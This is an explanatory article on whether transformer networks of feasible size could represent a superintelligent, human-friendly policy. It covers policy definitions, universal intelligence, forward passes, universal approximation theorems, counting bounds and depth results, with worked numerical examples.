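# Whether transformer networks can represent a superintelligent policy with stable, human-friendly values

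## What it means for a network to hold a policy

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost every large language model today, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using only multiplication, addition and a few simple functions, with numbers called weights that are set during training.

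Because a transformer's arithmetic is finite, mathematicians can prove theorems about what it can and cannot compute. Those theorems bear on whether a transformer small enough to build and run could represent a policy that is superintelligent, friendly to humans and stable in its values. People in AI safety usually argue about this question less formally. A network represents a policy if some setting of its weights computes that policy, whether or not training would find that setting. Values are stable if they keep guiding behaviour on unusual inputs, through long reasoning and when the system changes itself.

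### Policies

A policy is a rule that maps every history of observations and actions to the next action, or to a probability for each possible action. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, write it as a function π and illustrate it with a game. In each round, the player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar if the guess is correct. One policy ignores the history and always guesses one head, which is right half the time if the coins are fair. Another counts the heads so far and changes its guess once the coins look biased. Both assign an action to every possible history, including histories that will never occur. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so π could be a computer program, a person pressing buttons or even a function that no computer can calculate.

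A language model becomes a policy once someone adds a rule for picking tokens. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) defines a transformer decoder, the kind that generates text, as a function from the tokens so far to a probability distribution over the next one. Software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each token is an action, and the history is everything in the model's input: the user's messages, search results, the output of programs, and the tokens the model has already produced. A larger action, such as sending an email, is a string of tokens whose probability is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities.

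The same weights can give different policies, depending on the rule the software uses to pick each token from the network's probabilities. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that the computation inside the network is deterministic and that any randomness enters when the software samples. Suppose that after the words "Ann lost her" a network gives "keys" a probability of 0.67, "way" 0.24 and "temper" 0.09. Software that always takes the most likely token will produce "keys" every time. Software that samples in proportion to the probabilities will produce it 67% of the time, and software that first discards all but the top two tokens will produce it 74% of the time.

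The program around the model is also part of the policy. Kimi K3 is a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to its model card, K3 scored 91.2 on a web-browsing test when software compressed the history each time it reached 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 when the model received the full history. The difference is small, but the two set-ups map the same history to different actions.

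### Superintelligent policies

The best-known definition of superintelligence is an informal one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which applies the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program is not superintelligent in this sense, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. A superintelligent policy could still make mistakes every day, as long as people would make many more.

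Legg and Hutter offer a formula instead. They start from a verbal definition of intelligence, as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments, and make each part of it precise. An environment, written μ, is the counterpart of a policy: for every history it gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward, where a reward is a number between 0 and 1. The universal intelligence of a policy π is then

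$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that π can expect in μ. If the coin game paid 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, the policy that always guesses one head would have an expected total of 1/2, and the policy that always guesses two heads would have 1/4.
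- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.

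On this scale, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores near the bottom because it earns a high reward in one rather complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that learner earns a little reward in nearly every environment.

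AIXI is the policy with the highest possible score. At every step it weighs all the environments that fit its history, considers every way the future could go in each, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$ in general. This does not rule out superintelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense or Bostrom's, because neither requires perfection. Legg and Hutter describe a very intelligent agent as one that does well in most simple environments and reasonably well, compared with other agents, in many complex ones.

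The formula's weighting is awkward because it favors simple environments, which need not be important ones. The task of running a hospital takes a long description, so it carries almost no weight in the sum by itself. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects that appeal to Occam's razor. The scale has no mark for human level, and Legg and Hutter write that they do not know how well a person would score. The formula also doesn't measure friendliness, since the rewards belong to the environments and two policies could earn equal scores while treating people very differently.

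A definition closer to Bostrom's is therefore more useful here. A superintelligent policy does much better than the best humans on nearly all tasks that matter, though not perfectly. This definition is vaguer than Υ, but it describes what people hope for or worry about.

### One forward pass

A forward pass runs the input through all the network's layers once and produces one new token. The description below follows Kolaitis and Sengupta and uses the text "Ann lost her" as an example. The numbers are invented and far smaller than real ones.

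The network first looks up each token's vector, a list of $d$ numbers, in a table. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Suppose $d$ is 2, the first number is large for names of people, and the second is large for pronouns. If we ignore position, "Ann" becomes (2, 0), "lost" becomes (0, 0) and "her" becomes (0, 2).

Next comes attention, the operation that moves information between positions. The network multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position by three matrices of weights to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

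$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is high when the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, and $d_{\text{key}}$ is the dimension of those two vectors. The middle formula, the softmax, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output $y_i$ is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by another matrix, $W_O$. In a decoder, the sums include only position $i$ and earlier positions, so $y_i$ doesn't depend on later tokens.

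Suppose that the query matrix swaps the two numbers in a vector and that the other matrices leave vectors unchanged. The query at "her" is then (2, 0), which matches names:

| Token | Key and value | Query · key | Score (÷ √2) | e to the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.894 |
| lost | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.053 |
| her | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.053 |

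The weighted average is 0.894 × (2, 0) + 0.053 × (0, 0) + 0.053 × (0, 2), or about (1.79, 0.11). The network adds this to the vector already at "her", which gives (1.79, 2.11). The new vector carries the information that a person's name came earlier. Real networks run many of these operations, called attention heads, side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices.

The feed-forward part of the layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds constants again. One of the intermediate numbers might be max(0, first − 1), where "first" is the first number in the vector. For (1.79, 2.11), this is about 0.8. If a word that is not a name replaced "Ann", the first number at "her" would be 0, and so would the result. In a three-token text that ends in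 "her", this number is therefore positive if a name came earlier and zero otherwise. The network adds the output of the second matrix to the vector, which completes the layer.

Each later layer repeats the procedure with its own weights, taking the previous layer's vectors as input, so it can build on earlier results. Real layers also rescale their vectors at certain points. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave this out, but note that it can drastically change what a transformer can compute, depending on how one models it. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, then applies the softmax again to turn the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2 for "keys", 1 for "way" and 0 for "temper" would give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

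### What stays fixed and what grows

After training, the number of layers, the width of the vectors, the number of heads and the weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The lengths of the input and output can vary. Kolaitis and Sengupta do not count input length among a transformer's parameters, since the same weights can process three tokens or a million. In practice, developers set a maximum length, called the context window.

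A longer input requires more computation, but hardware can do most of it in parallel. Each attention head makes 6 comparisons for three tokens and about 500 billion for a million. The number of layers, and therefore the number of sequential stages, is the same in both cases. A network gets more sequential stages only by writing tokens and reading them back, which is called chain of thought.

Because the weights are fixed, anything the system learns during use must also come from its history. A transformer playing the coin game can store a running count of heads only in the text, so it must either write the count down or recount from the past rounds. When a model reasons in writing, its reasoning becomes part of the history that later actions depend on. Kimi (2026) warns in the announcement of K3 that output may become highly unstable if the surrounding software doesn't pass earlier reasoning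 back to the model.

### Existing, being found and being recognised

Saying that a transformer "can" do something could mean that a suitable setting of its weights exists, that training reaches such a setting, or that someone can tell when training has reached one.

Suppose we want a network to add two twenty-digit numbers and write the sum from right to left, one digit per forward pass. Weights that do this exist, and an engineer could set them by hand, because each digit of the sum depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry from the column to the right. The network can work out that carry from the digits in the column to the right, including the sum digit it has just written.

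Training, by contrast, starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to make the right answers in a set of examples more probable. It may produce weights that give the right sum except when a carry starts in the last column and runs through all the others. Fewer than one in 10¹⁹ random pairs of numbers produces such a carry, so the examples would almost never correct the fault.

Ordinary testing would not reveal it either. There are 10⁴⁰ possible pairs, and a billion random trials would almost certainly show no errors. A tester who knows how addition works and where it tends to go wrong would try long carries on purpose or examine the weights, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a policy that outperforms every human. Legg and Hutter describe a related problem with their own measure, which covers infinitely many environments, while a practical test can sample only a finite number.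 They compare this to testing a sequence for randomness, where a sequence can pass every test and still have a pattern that the tests miss.

Strobl and colleagues call expressivity, meaning what a network can represent, a prerequisite for trainability. If no setting of the weights computes a function, training cannot produce a network that does. But a proof that such a setting exists does not show that training would find it or that anyone could recognize it. Most theorems about transformers address only whether such a setting exists.

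### The size of current models

It is also easy to show that a suitable network exists if it can be any size, so the question needs a size limit. The best-documented large models are those whose developers publish the weights. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (nearly all of them weights of the kind described above), 93 layers, vectors of width 7,168, 96 attention heads and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Its context window holds 1,048,576 tokens. At roughly four bits per weight, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes.

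K3 uses only a fraction of those parameters for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Almost every layer contains 896 alternative feed-forward networks and selects 16 of them for each token, which leaves 104 billion parameters active. Each active parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 200 billion operations per token. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral previewed in October 2026, has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that training took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors.

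A proof about standard attention does not automatically carry over to K3 or its successor, K3.1 Pro, because both depart from the textbook design. In K3, only 24 of the 93 layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which uses less compute and keeps a running summary of the text. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, those 24 layers select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

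In July 2026, Raschka described K3 as by far the biggest open-weight model, but it is probably not the biggest overall. The companies with the strongest systems keep their parameter counts secret, and the figures that circulate are unreliable. TMTPost's August 2026 article *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives 3.5 trillion parameters for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and repeats a rumour of 10 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-6, but it also attributes one of Anthropic's models to OpenAI.

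A reasonable standard for feasible size is a few trillion parameters, about a hundred layers and a context of about a million tokens, though the parameter count could grow ten- or a hundredfold. A construction that needs 10¹⁴ parameters is at the edge of that range, and one that needs 10³⁰ is of purely mathematical interest.

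## Universal approximation theorems

Universal approximation theorems show that large enough networks of a given type can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired. The theorems have conditions on the function, its inputs, what counts as close and the size of the network, which people often leave out when they shorten the result to "a neural network can approximate anything".

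### The 1989 theorems

The two classic papers deal with a network much simpler than a transformer, with a single layer of hidden units between input and output. It takes a list $x$ of $n$ numbers and computes

$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j \, \sigma(y_j \cdot x + \theta_j)$$

Each of the $N$ hidden units forms a weighted sum of the inputs with its own weights $y_j$, adds a constant $\theta_j$ and applies a fixed function σ. The network's output is a weighted sum of the results. The function σ is sigmoidal, meaning it approaches 1 for large positive inputs and 0 for large negative ones, as $1/(1+e^{-t})$ does.

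*Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) proves that for any continuous function $f$ on the unit cube $[0,1]^n$, any continuous sigmoidal function σ and any error ε greater than zero, some number of units and some choice of weights give a network $G$ with $|G(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in the cube. A function is continuous if a small enough change in its input changes its output only slightly. The theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

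Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) independently reached the same result in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, under slightly different conditions. Their σ may have jumps but must never decrease, and the inputs may come from any closed and bounded set. They also showed that networks can approximate functions with jumps in a weaker sense: for any probability distribution over the inputs, some network is within ε of the target except on inputs whose total probability is less than ε.

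The feed-forward part of a transformer uses the function max(0, t), which is not sigmoidal because it grows without bound. But max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so two such units can replace one sigmoidal unit.

### Bumps

Cybenko proves the theorem by showing that a contradiction follows if networks cannot approximate some continuous function. He does not construct the weights. Building a function out of bumps makes it easier to see why the theorem is true.

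With one input, a unit with a very large weight is almost a step function, with output near 0 to the left of some point $a$ and near 1 to the right. Subtracting a second unit that steps up at a later point $b$ gives a bump with height 1 between $a$ and $b$ and height 0 elsewhere. Ten bumps can approximate $x^2$ between 0 and 1 if each covers a tenth of the interval and is as high as $x^2$ at the middle of its piece. The last bump has height 0.95², or 0.9025, while $x^2$ runs from 0.81 to 1 on that piece. These ten bumps use 20 units and keep the error below 0.1 everywhere. A hundred narrower bumps bring the error below 0.01. The same method works for any continuous function, because the function hardly varies within a narrow enough piece.

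With two inputs, a pair of units makes a ridge that runs across the square. Two ridges at right angles add to 2 where they cross and 1 along the rest of each ridge. A second layer of units that respond only above 1.5 removes everything except the crossing, which leaves a bump on one small square. Cybenko had already given a constructive proof for two hidden layers, and his 1989 theorem shows that one is enough.

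The problem is that the number of bumps grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At ten pieces per input, one input needs 10 bumps, two need 100, and $n$ need $10^n$. Hornik and colleagues write that their results do not address how many units a given accuracy takes. Cybenko strongly suspects that "the overwhelming majority of approximation problems will require astronomical numbers of terms".

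### The transformer version

Universal approximation is less obvious for transformers, because they apply the same weights at every position and move information between positions only through pairwise comparisons of tokens. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues gave the first proof in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019). They considered continuous functions, on a closed and bounded domain, that map a sequence of $n$ tokens with $d$ numbers each to another sequence of the same shape. For any such function and any ε > 0, some transformer approximates it with average error at most ε. Each layer needs only two attention heads of size 1 and four feed-forward units, whatever $n$ and $d$ are, but the number of layers is unlimited. The proof omits the layer normalization used in real transformers and allows attention to later tokens as well as earlier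 ones.

Without position information, such a transformer treats its input as an unordered collection, so swapping two tokens only swaps their outputs. "Ann hired Bob" and "Bob hired Ann" would give the same vector at "Ann". Yun and colleagues therefore encode position in the input by adding 0 to every number in the first token, 1 to every number in the second, and so on. If the original numbers lie between 0 and 1, the size of each new number shows which position it belongs to.

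Feed-forward layers then round every number down to a multiple of some small δ. This divides the input space into cells of side δ, and the network gives the same output for all inputs in a cell.

Next, attention layers give each token a code that depends on the entire sequence. The word "I" must get different codes in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", because the feed-forward layers that follow see only one position at a time. In a simplified example without position numbers, δ is 0.1 and the two tokens are single numbers, rounded to 0.2 and 0.5. One attention layer raises the smaller value by ten times the gap between the two, to 0.2 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.2. A later layer raises the other value by ten times the new gap, to 0.5 + 10 × 2.7 = 27.5. This final value is different for every pair. For example, 0.3 and 0.6 give 27.6, although they have the same gap as 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.6 give 36.6.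 A last attention layer adds a thousand times the larger value to both tokens, which gives the codes 27,503.2 and 27,527.5, each of which identifies both the pair and one token within it.

The remaining feed-forward layers are a lookup table. Each layer responds to a single code and replaces it with the output that the target function requires there, so the network needs one layer for every token of every cell. The layer counts for cells of side 0.1 are as follows, with the lookup count correct up to a constant factor:

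| Input | Rounding, $dn/\delta$ | Coding, $n(1/\delta)^d + 1$ | Lookup, $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens of 1 number | 20 | 21 | 200 |
| 3 tokens of 2 numbers | 60 | 301 | 3 million |
| 10 tokens of 4 numbers | 400 | 100,001 | 10⁴¹ |

At the scale of Kimi K3, which has 93 layers, $dn$ is about 7.5 billion, and the lookup table would need more than 10 to the power of 7.5 billion layers.

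Yun and colleagues argue that no construction could avoid this growth in the worst case. A continuous function can take unrelated values in different cells, and a network that approximates every such function must be large enough to store all of those values. Many continuous functions are far easier to approximate. For example, a single weighted sum exactly computes the average of the 40 numbers in the last row of the table.

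### Relative positions

Many current models use relative positions rather than adding position numbers to the tokens, so the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The most popular relative method, rotary position embedding, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. *ExPe* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Qwen models among those that use it.

*Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that transformers with only relative positions are not universal, however deep and wide they are. The proof feeds the network a sequence of identical tokens. Attention weights add up to 1, so each position receives a weighted average of identical values, which is that same value however relative distances change the weights. The feed-forward part treats every position alike, so all positions are still identical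 after every layer. If the target for four identical tokens is 2 at the first position and 0 at the other three, the best the network can do is output 0.5 everywhere. Scaling up the target makes the error arbitrarily large.

This failure is easy to avoid in practice, because the proof does not apply if the text begins with a special token that appears nowhere else. Luo and colleagues fix the design itself by multiplying each attention weight by a learned factor that depends on distance, so the weights no longer have to add up to 1. They prove that the modified transformer is universal when error is measured as an average. In their experiments, it also learned two toy tasks on which the standard relative methods failed: identifying positions and picking out the even-numbered tokens. *Sessa* (2026) gives a universality lemma for transformers that use rotary positions, see only earlier tokens,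 and have additional components called adapters. Its construction assigns each position a distinct number.

### Average and worst-case error

Inputs made of exactly identical tokens take up no volume in the cube of possible inputs, so Luo and colleagues' counterexample does not rule out a small average error. Yun and colleagues measure the distance between the target $f$ and the network $g$ by

$$d_p(f, g) = \left( \int \lVert f(X) - g(X) \rVert_p^p \, dX \right)^{1/p}$$

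With $p = 1$ on a domain of volume 1, the $L^p$ error is the average error over all inputs. The worst-case error is the largest error on any input.

Suppose the output is the probability of a disastrous action. The target policy always gives 0, and so does the network, except in a region with one billionth of the cube's volume, where it gives 1. The average error is one in a billion, which would satisfy almost any requirement, but the worst-case error is 1. A system that made a billion decisions a day, with inputs spread evenly over the cube, would take the disastrous action about once a day.

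The average error over the cube is even less informative for real inputs, because they are not spread evenly. Yun and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem without position information, using a network that outputs zero whenever two tokens round to the same values. For ten tokens of four numbers each and cells of side 0.1, this happens in less than half a percent of the cube, and the share shrinks as the cells do, so the theorem holds. But nearly every paragraph of English repeats a word such as "the", and the network would output zero for each of those paragraphs. Moreover, a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens allows only finitely many texts of a given length, and finitely many points have no volume, so a small average error does not by itself guarantee anything about any of them. Hornik and colleagues' version allows any probability distribution, so it can weight texts by how often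 they occur, but it then guarantees nothing about inputs that are rare under that distribution.

Yun and colleagues' theorem bounds the average error, but other theorems bound the error at every point. Cybenko's is one. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) cites such a theorem for transformers, and a survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025), describes another. Some transformers therefore have a small error everywhere, and the average in Yun and colleagues' theorem comes from their method of proof.

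Yes-or-no decisions raise a separate problem, because a policy that permits an action on one side of a boundary and forbids it on the other has a jump there, which a continuous network cannot reproduce exactly. Cybenko proves that the total volume of misclassified inputs can be made arbitrarily small, but this result does not control where they lie. He then shows that when one class is a closed set $D$, a network can correctly classify every point of $D$ and every point farther than ε from $D$. If $D$ contains all the situations in which an action would be disastrous, the only mistakes are false alarms within ε of $D$. However, this requires an exact definition of $D$, which the theorem does not provide.

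### Rates and rounding

He, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, give the most informative recent result on size. They keep the softmax, the max(0, t) units and the step that adds each layer's output to its input, whereas most earlier proofs altered at least one of these. Their targets are Hölder functions, whose outputs obey

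$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le K \lVert x - y \rVert^{\alpha}$$

for some constant $K$ and some α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the output can change at most $K$ times as fast as the input. Let $d_0$ be the total count of numbers in the input and ε the permitted error, again an average. The number of blocks (an attention layer plus a feed-forward layer) that is enough for every function in the class then lies between roughly

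$$\varepsilon^{-d_0/(4\alpha)} \quad \text{and} \quad \varepsilon^{-d_0/\alpha}$$

For 40 input numbers, an error of 0.1 and α = 1, this is between 10¹⁰ and 10⁴⁰ blocks, ignoring constant factors. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises the range to between 10²⁰ and 10⁸⁰. For 7,168 input numbers, the width of one token vector in K3, even the lower figure is 10¹⁷⁹² at an error of 0.1.

He and colleagues present the lower bound as the first of its kind for transformers. They derive it from the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of networks can label yes or no in every possible combination. Transformers that approximate every Hölder function to within ε have a VC dimension of at least about $\varepsilon^{-d_0/\alpha}$. Transformers with $D$ blocks of fixed width have a VC dimension of at most about $D^4$, so $D$ must be at least about $\varepsilon^{-d_0/(4\alpha)}$. The true requirement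 may be higher, since He and colleagues think the $D^4$ limit is too high.

Their construction needs one attention layer to assign the codes, while Yun and colleagues' needs 100,001 for ten tokens of four numbers each. But it requires extreme precision. For the same ten tokens and a grid of side 0.1, the proof guarantees a gap between codes of only about $e^{-10^{167}}$, a number with more than 10¹⁶⁶ zeros after the decimal point. Language models usually store each number in 32 bits or fewer, and even the 64-bit format rounds so small a gap to zero.

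Park and colleagues study transformers that round after every operation, as computers do, instead of assuming exact arithmetic. For short sequences, these transformers can exactly represent every function in which reordering the input tokens merely reorders the outputs. They cannot do so for long sequences, because repeated addition eventually stops changing the total. In the standard 16-bit format, for example, adding 1 over and over stops at 2,048 because the format cannot store 2,049. A network that sums over its input this way cannot distinguish 2,048 copies of a token from 3,000. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of additions, so a transformer can pick up some information about word order without any position numbers.

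### "A friendly superintelligence is in there somewhere"

People often argue from these theorems that some neural network must be a friendly superintelligence, because neural networks can approximate any function and a friendly superintelligent policy is a function.

The conditions on the target are easy to meet. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length has finitely many possible histories, and a policy assigns each one a list of probabilities. A continuous function can pass through any finite set of points, so every such policy has a continuous extension to a bounded domain. An approximation is enough because a superintelligent policy doesn't have to be perfect, but the errors must be small in the worst case, not only on average. If the chance that the network picks a different token from the target policy is at most one in a billion at every step, the chance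 of any difference over a million tokens is at most one in a thousand.

The theorems also assume that the target function is given. They do not show that any policy is both superintelligent and friendly, or specify what such a policy would do. Hornik and colleagues write that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be poor learning, too few hidden units or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. If people disagree about which action is friendly in a given situation, "the friendly policy" does not define a single function for a network to approximate.

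Even if a suitable policy exists, the argument establishes very little, because it allows a network of any size. Hornik and colleagues prove that a network with $k$ hidden units can match any function exactly on $k$ points, so one hidden unit per possible history is enough for any policy that always picks a definite token. With K3's vocabulary and context length, the number of units would have about 5.5 million digits. By the same proof, there is a network that plays perfect chess, one that is superintelligent and hostile, and one that answers correctly when asked for next month's lottery numbers. These networks exist in the same sense that a book containing those numbers exists among all possible books.

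Abbasi and Hooshmand describe a result in which the weights of a suitable network stay frozen and only a set of vectors placed before the input changes. With the right vectors, the network can approximate any continuous function, so the same weights could approximate either a friendly policy or a hostile one. Finding the right vectors is the hard part. The survey notes that universality guarantees often do not address optimization, and the proof for frozen networks does not show that training would find these vectors.

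The enormous layer counts do not show that a friendly superintelligent policy is too large for any feasible network, because the lower bounds apply to the hardest functions in a class, which are close to arbitrary tables. Functions with more structure can need much smaller networks. For example, *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) proves that, on a family of retrieval tasks, too few attention heads make the required network size grow unfavourably with sequence length, and enough heads avoid this growth. K3 assigns probabilities after every one of its possible histories with only 2.8 trillion parameters, and many of the resulting answers are useful. Whether a friendly superintelligent policy has enough structure to fit in a network of similar size depends on the policy, and universal approximation theorems cannot settle this because they hold for all continuous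 functions, regardless of structure.

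## How many functions fit in a network of feasible size

A simple count shows that a network of any fixed size can represent only a tiny fraction of the functions that universal approximation theorems cover.

### The counting bound

In *The Synthesis of Two-Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), a paper on relay circuits, Claude Shannon concluded that almost every yes-or-no function of $n$ bits needs a circuit with at least about $2^n/n$ parts. An input of $n$ bits can take $2^n$ values, and a function assigns one of two answers to each value, so there are $2^{2^n}$ such functions. There are 16 functions of two bits, 256 of three, about 4.3 billion of five, and for ten bits a number with 309 digits. The number of different circuits grows far more slowly as parts are added, so circuits much smaller than Shannon's bound can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions.

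The same comparison works for neural networks. A network with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{Pb}$ settings, and each setting computes one function. The network can therefore represent every yes-or-no function of $n$ bits only if

$$2^{Pb} \ge 2^{2^n}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad Pb \ge 2^n$$

A trillion 16-bit parameters hold 16 trillion bits. Specifying an arbitrary yes-or-no function takes $2^{43}$ bits, about 8.8 trillion, if the input is 43 bits long, and $2^{44}$ bits, about 17.6 trillion, if it is 44 bits long. A network of this size therefore cannot represent every function of 44 bits. At most one in $2^{1.6 \text{ trillion}}$ of those functions can be computed by any setting of its weights. One token from Kimi K3's vocabulary carries about 17 bits, so 44 bits is less than three tokens of text. K3's weights hold about 11 trillion bits, so the same limit applies to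 it. A model a hundred times as large would raise the limit by only six or seven bits, because each extra bit of input doubles the storage required.

There are fewer functions than weight settings, because different settings can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their weights doesn't change the function. A long chain of thought doesn't raise the limit if the software always picks the most likely token, since the weights still determine the final answer to every input. New information in the context raises it, but a full context of a million tokens adds only about 18 million bits, or two megabytes.

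The bound also depends on the weights having finitely many digits. A single number of unlimited precision could store a table of any length in its digits, so theorems that assume exact arithmetic can describe networks that no computer could hold.

### Lookup tables

A lookup table stores the answer to every possible input instead of computing it. It can represent any function, but a table of yes-or-no answers for 44-bit inputs takes up 2.2 terabytes, and each additional input bit doubles its size. The transformer that Yun and colleagues constructed contains such a table.

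The philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length, such as an hour. When a judge types a line, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that line and types the next line. After each later line from the judge, it does the same with a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, until the hour is up. Such a machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block thinks all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He accepts that nobody could build the machine, but says his argument only requires it to be logically possible.

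The table would be far too large to store. If a conversation lasts 1,000 tokens and only two tokens make sense at each position, there are $2^{1000}$, or about 10³⁰¹, sensible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the table's size matters. The table "works", he writes, but the resources it requires grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. To conclude from this that no feasible program could pass the test, a sceptic would have to defend the much stronger claim that every program that passes needs exponential time, memory or length, so that the table is essentially the best possible. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) notes that current mathematics cannot prove that simulating a human brain needs exponential resources. The sceptic's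 claim is also hard to believe, since people hold conversations even though their brains are too small to store the table.

### Functions with structure

Functions with structure can be far easier to compute than the counting bound suggests, as was also the case with He and colleagues' lower bound. Parity, the function that indicates whether an odd number of input bits are 1, has a table of 17.6 trillion entries for 44 bits, yet 43 two-input gates compute it. A binary circuit with fewer than 350 gates can add any of the 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers.

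Andrew Barron identified a broad class of functions that small networks can approximate in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993). The Fourier transform writes a function $f$ as a combination of waves, where $\hat f(\omega)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency ω. Barron's class consists of functions whose strengths, each multiplied by the size of its frequency, have a finite total $C_f$. For any such function and any number $N$ of hidden units, some network with one hidden layer satisfies

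$$C_f = \int |\omega| \, |\hat f(\omega)| \, d\omega, \qquad \text{root-mean-square error} \le \frac{2 r C_f}{\sqrt{N}}$$

on inputs within distance $r$ of the origin. The number of inputs does not appear in the exponent, as it does in the bounds for arbitrary continuous functions. Take the bell-shaped function $e^{-|x|^2/2}$ of 40 inputs, for which $C_f$ is at most $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. With $r = 1$, 1.6 million units are enough for an error of 0.01. At the same error, the hardest Hölder functions of 40 inputs need at least about 10²⁰ transformer blocks by He and colleagues' lower bound.

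The proof relies on random sampling, as an opinion poll does. A function in Barron's class is, up to a constant factor, an average over infinitely many simple units. The error of a random sample of $N$ units shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, just as a poll's accuracy depends on how many people answer it and hardly at all on the size of the country.

But $C_f$ can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as Barron pointed out. No known method can calculate $C_f$ for a policy that answers questions in English, so the theorem doesn't show that such a policy fits in a network of feasible size.

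The arrangement of the units matters as well as their number. Matus Telgarsky proved this in *Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks* (2016) with functions built from a simple tent shape:

$$t(x) = \max(0, 2x) - \max(0, 4x - 2)$$

The tent function $t(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying $t$ to its own output gives two tents, applying it again gives four, and 20 applications give a zigzag with $2^{20}$ (about a million) straight pieces. A network with 20 layers of two units each computes this zigzag exactly. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can add only one corner, so the same function needs about a million units. By Telgarsky's theorem, for every $k$ there is a function that a network with about $k^3$ narrow layers computes, but that no network with about $k$ layers can approximate unless it has about $2^k$ units.

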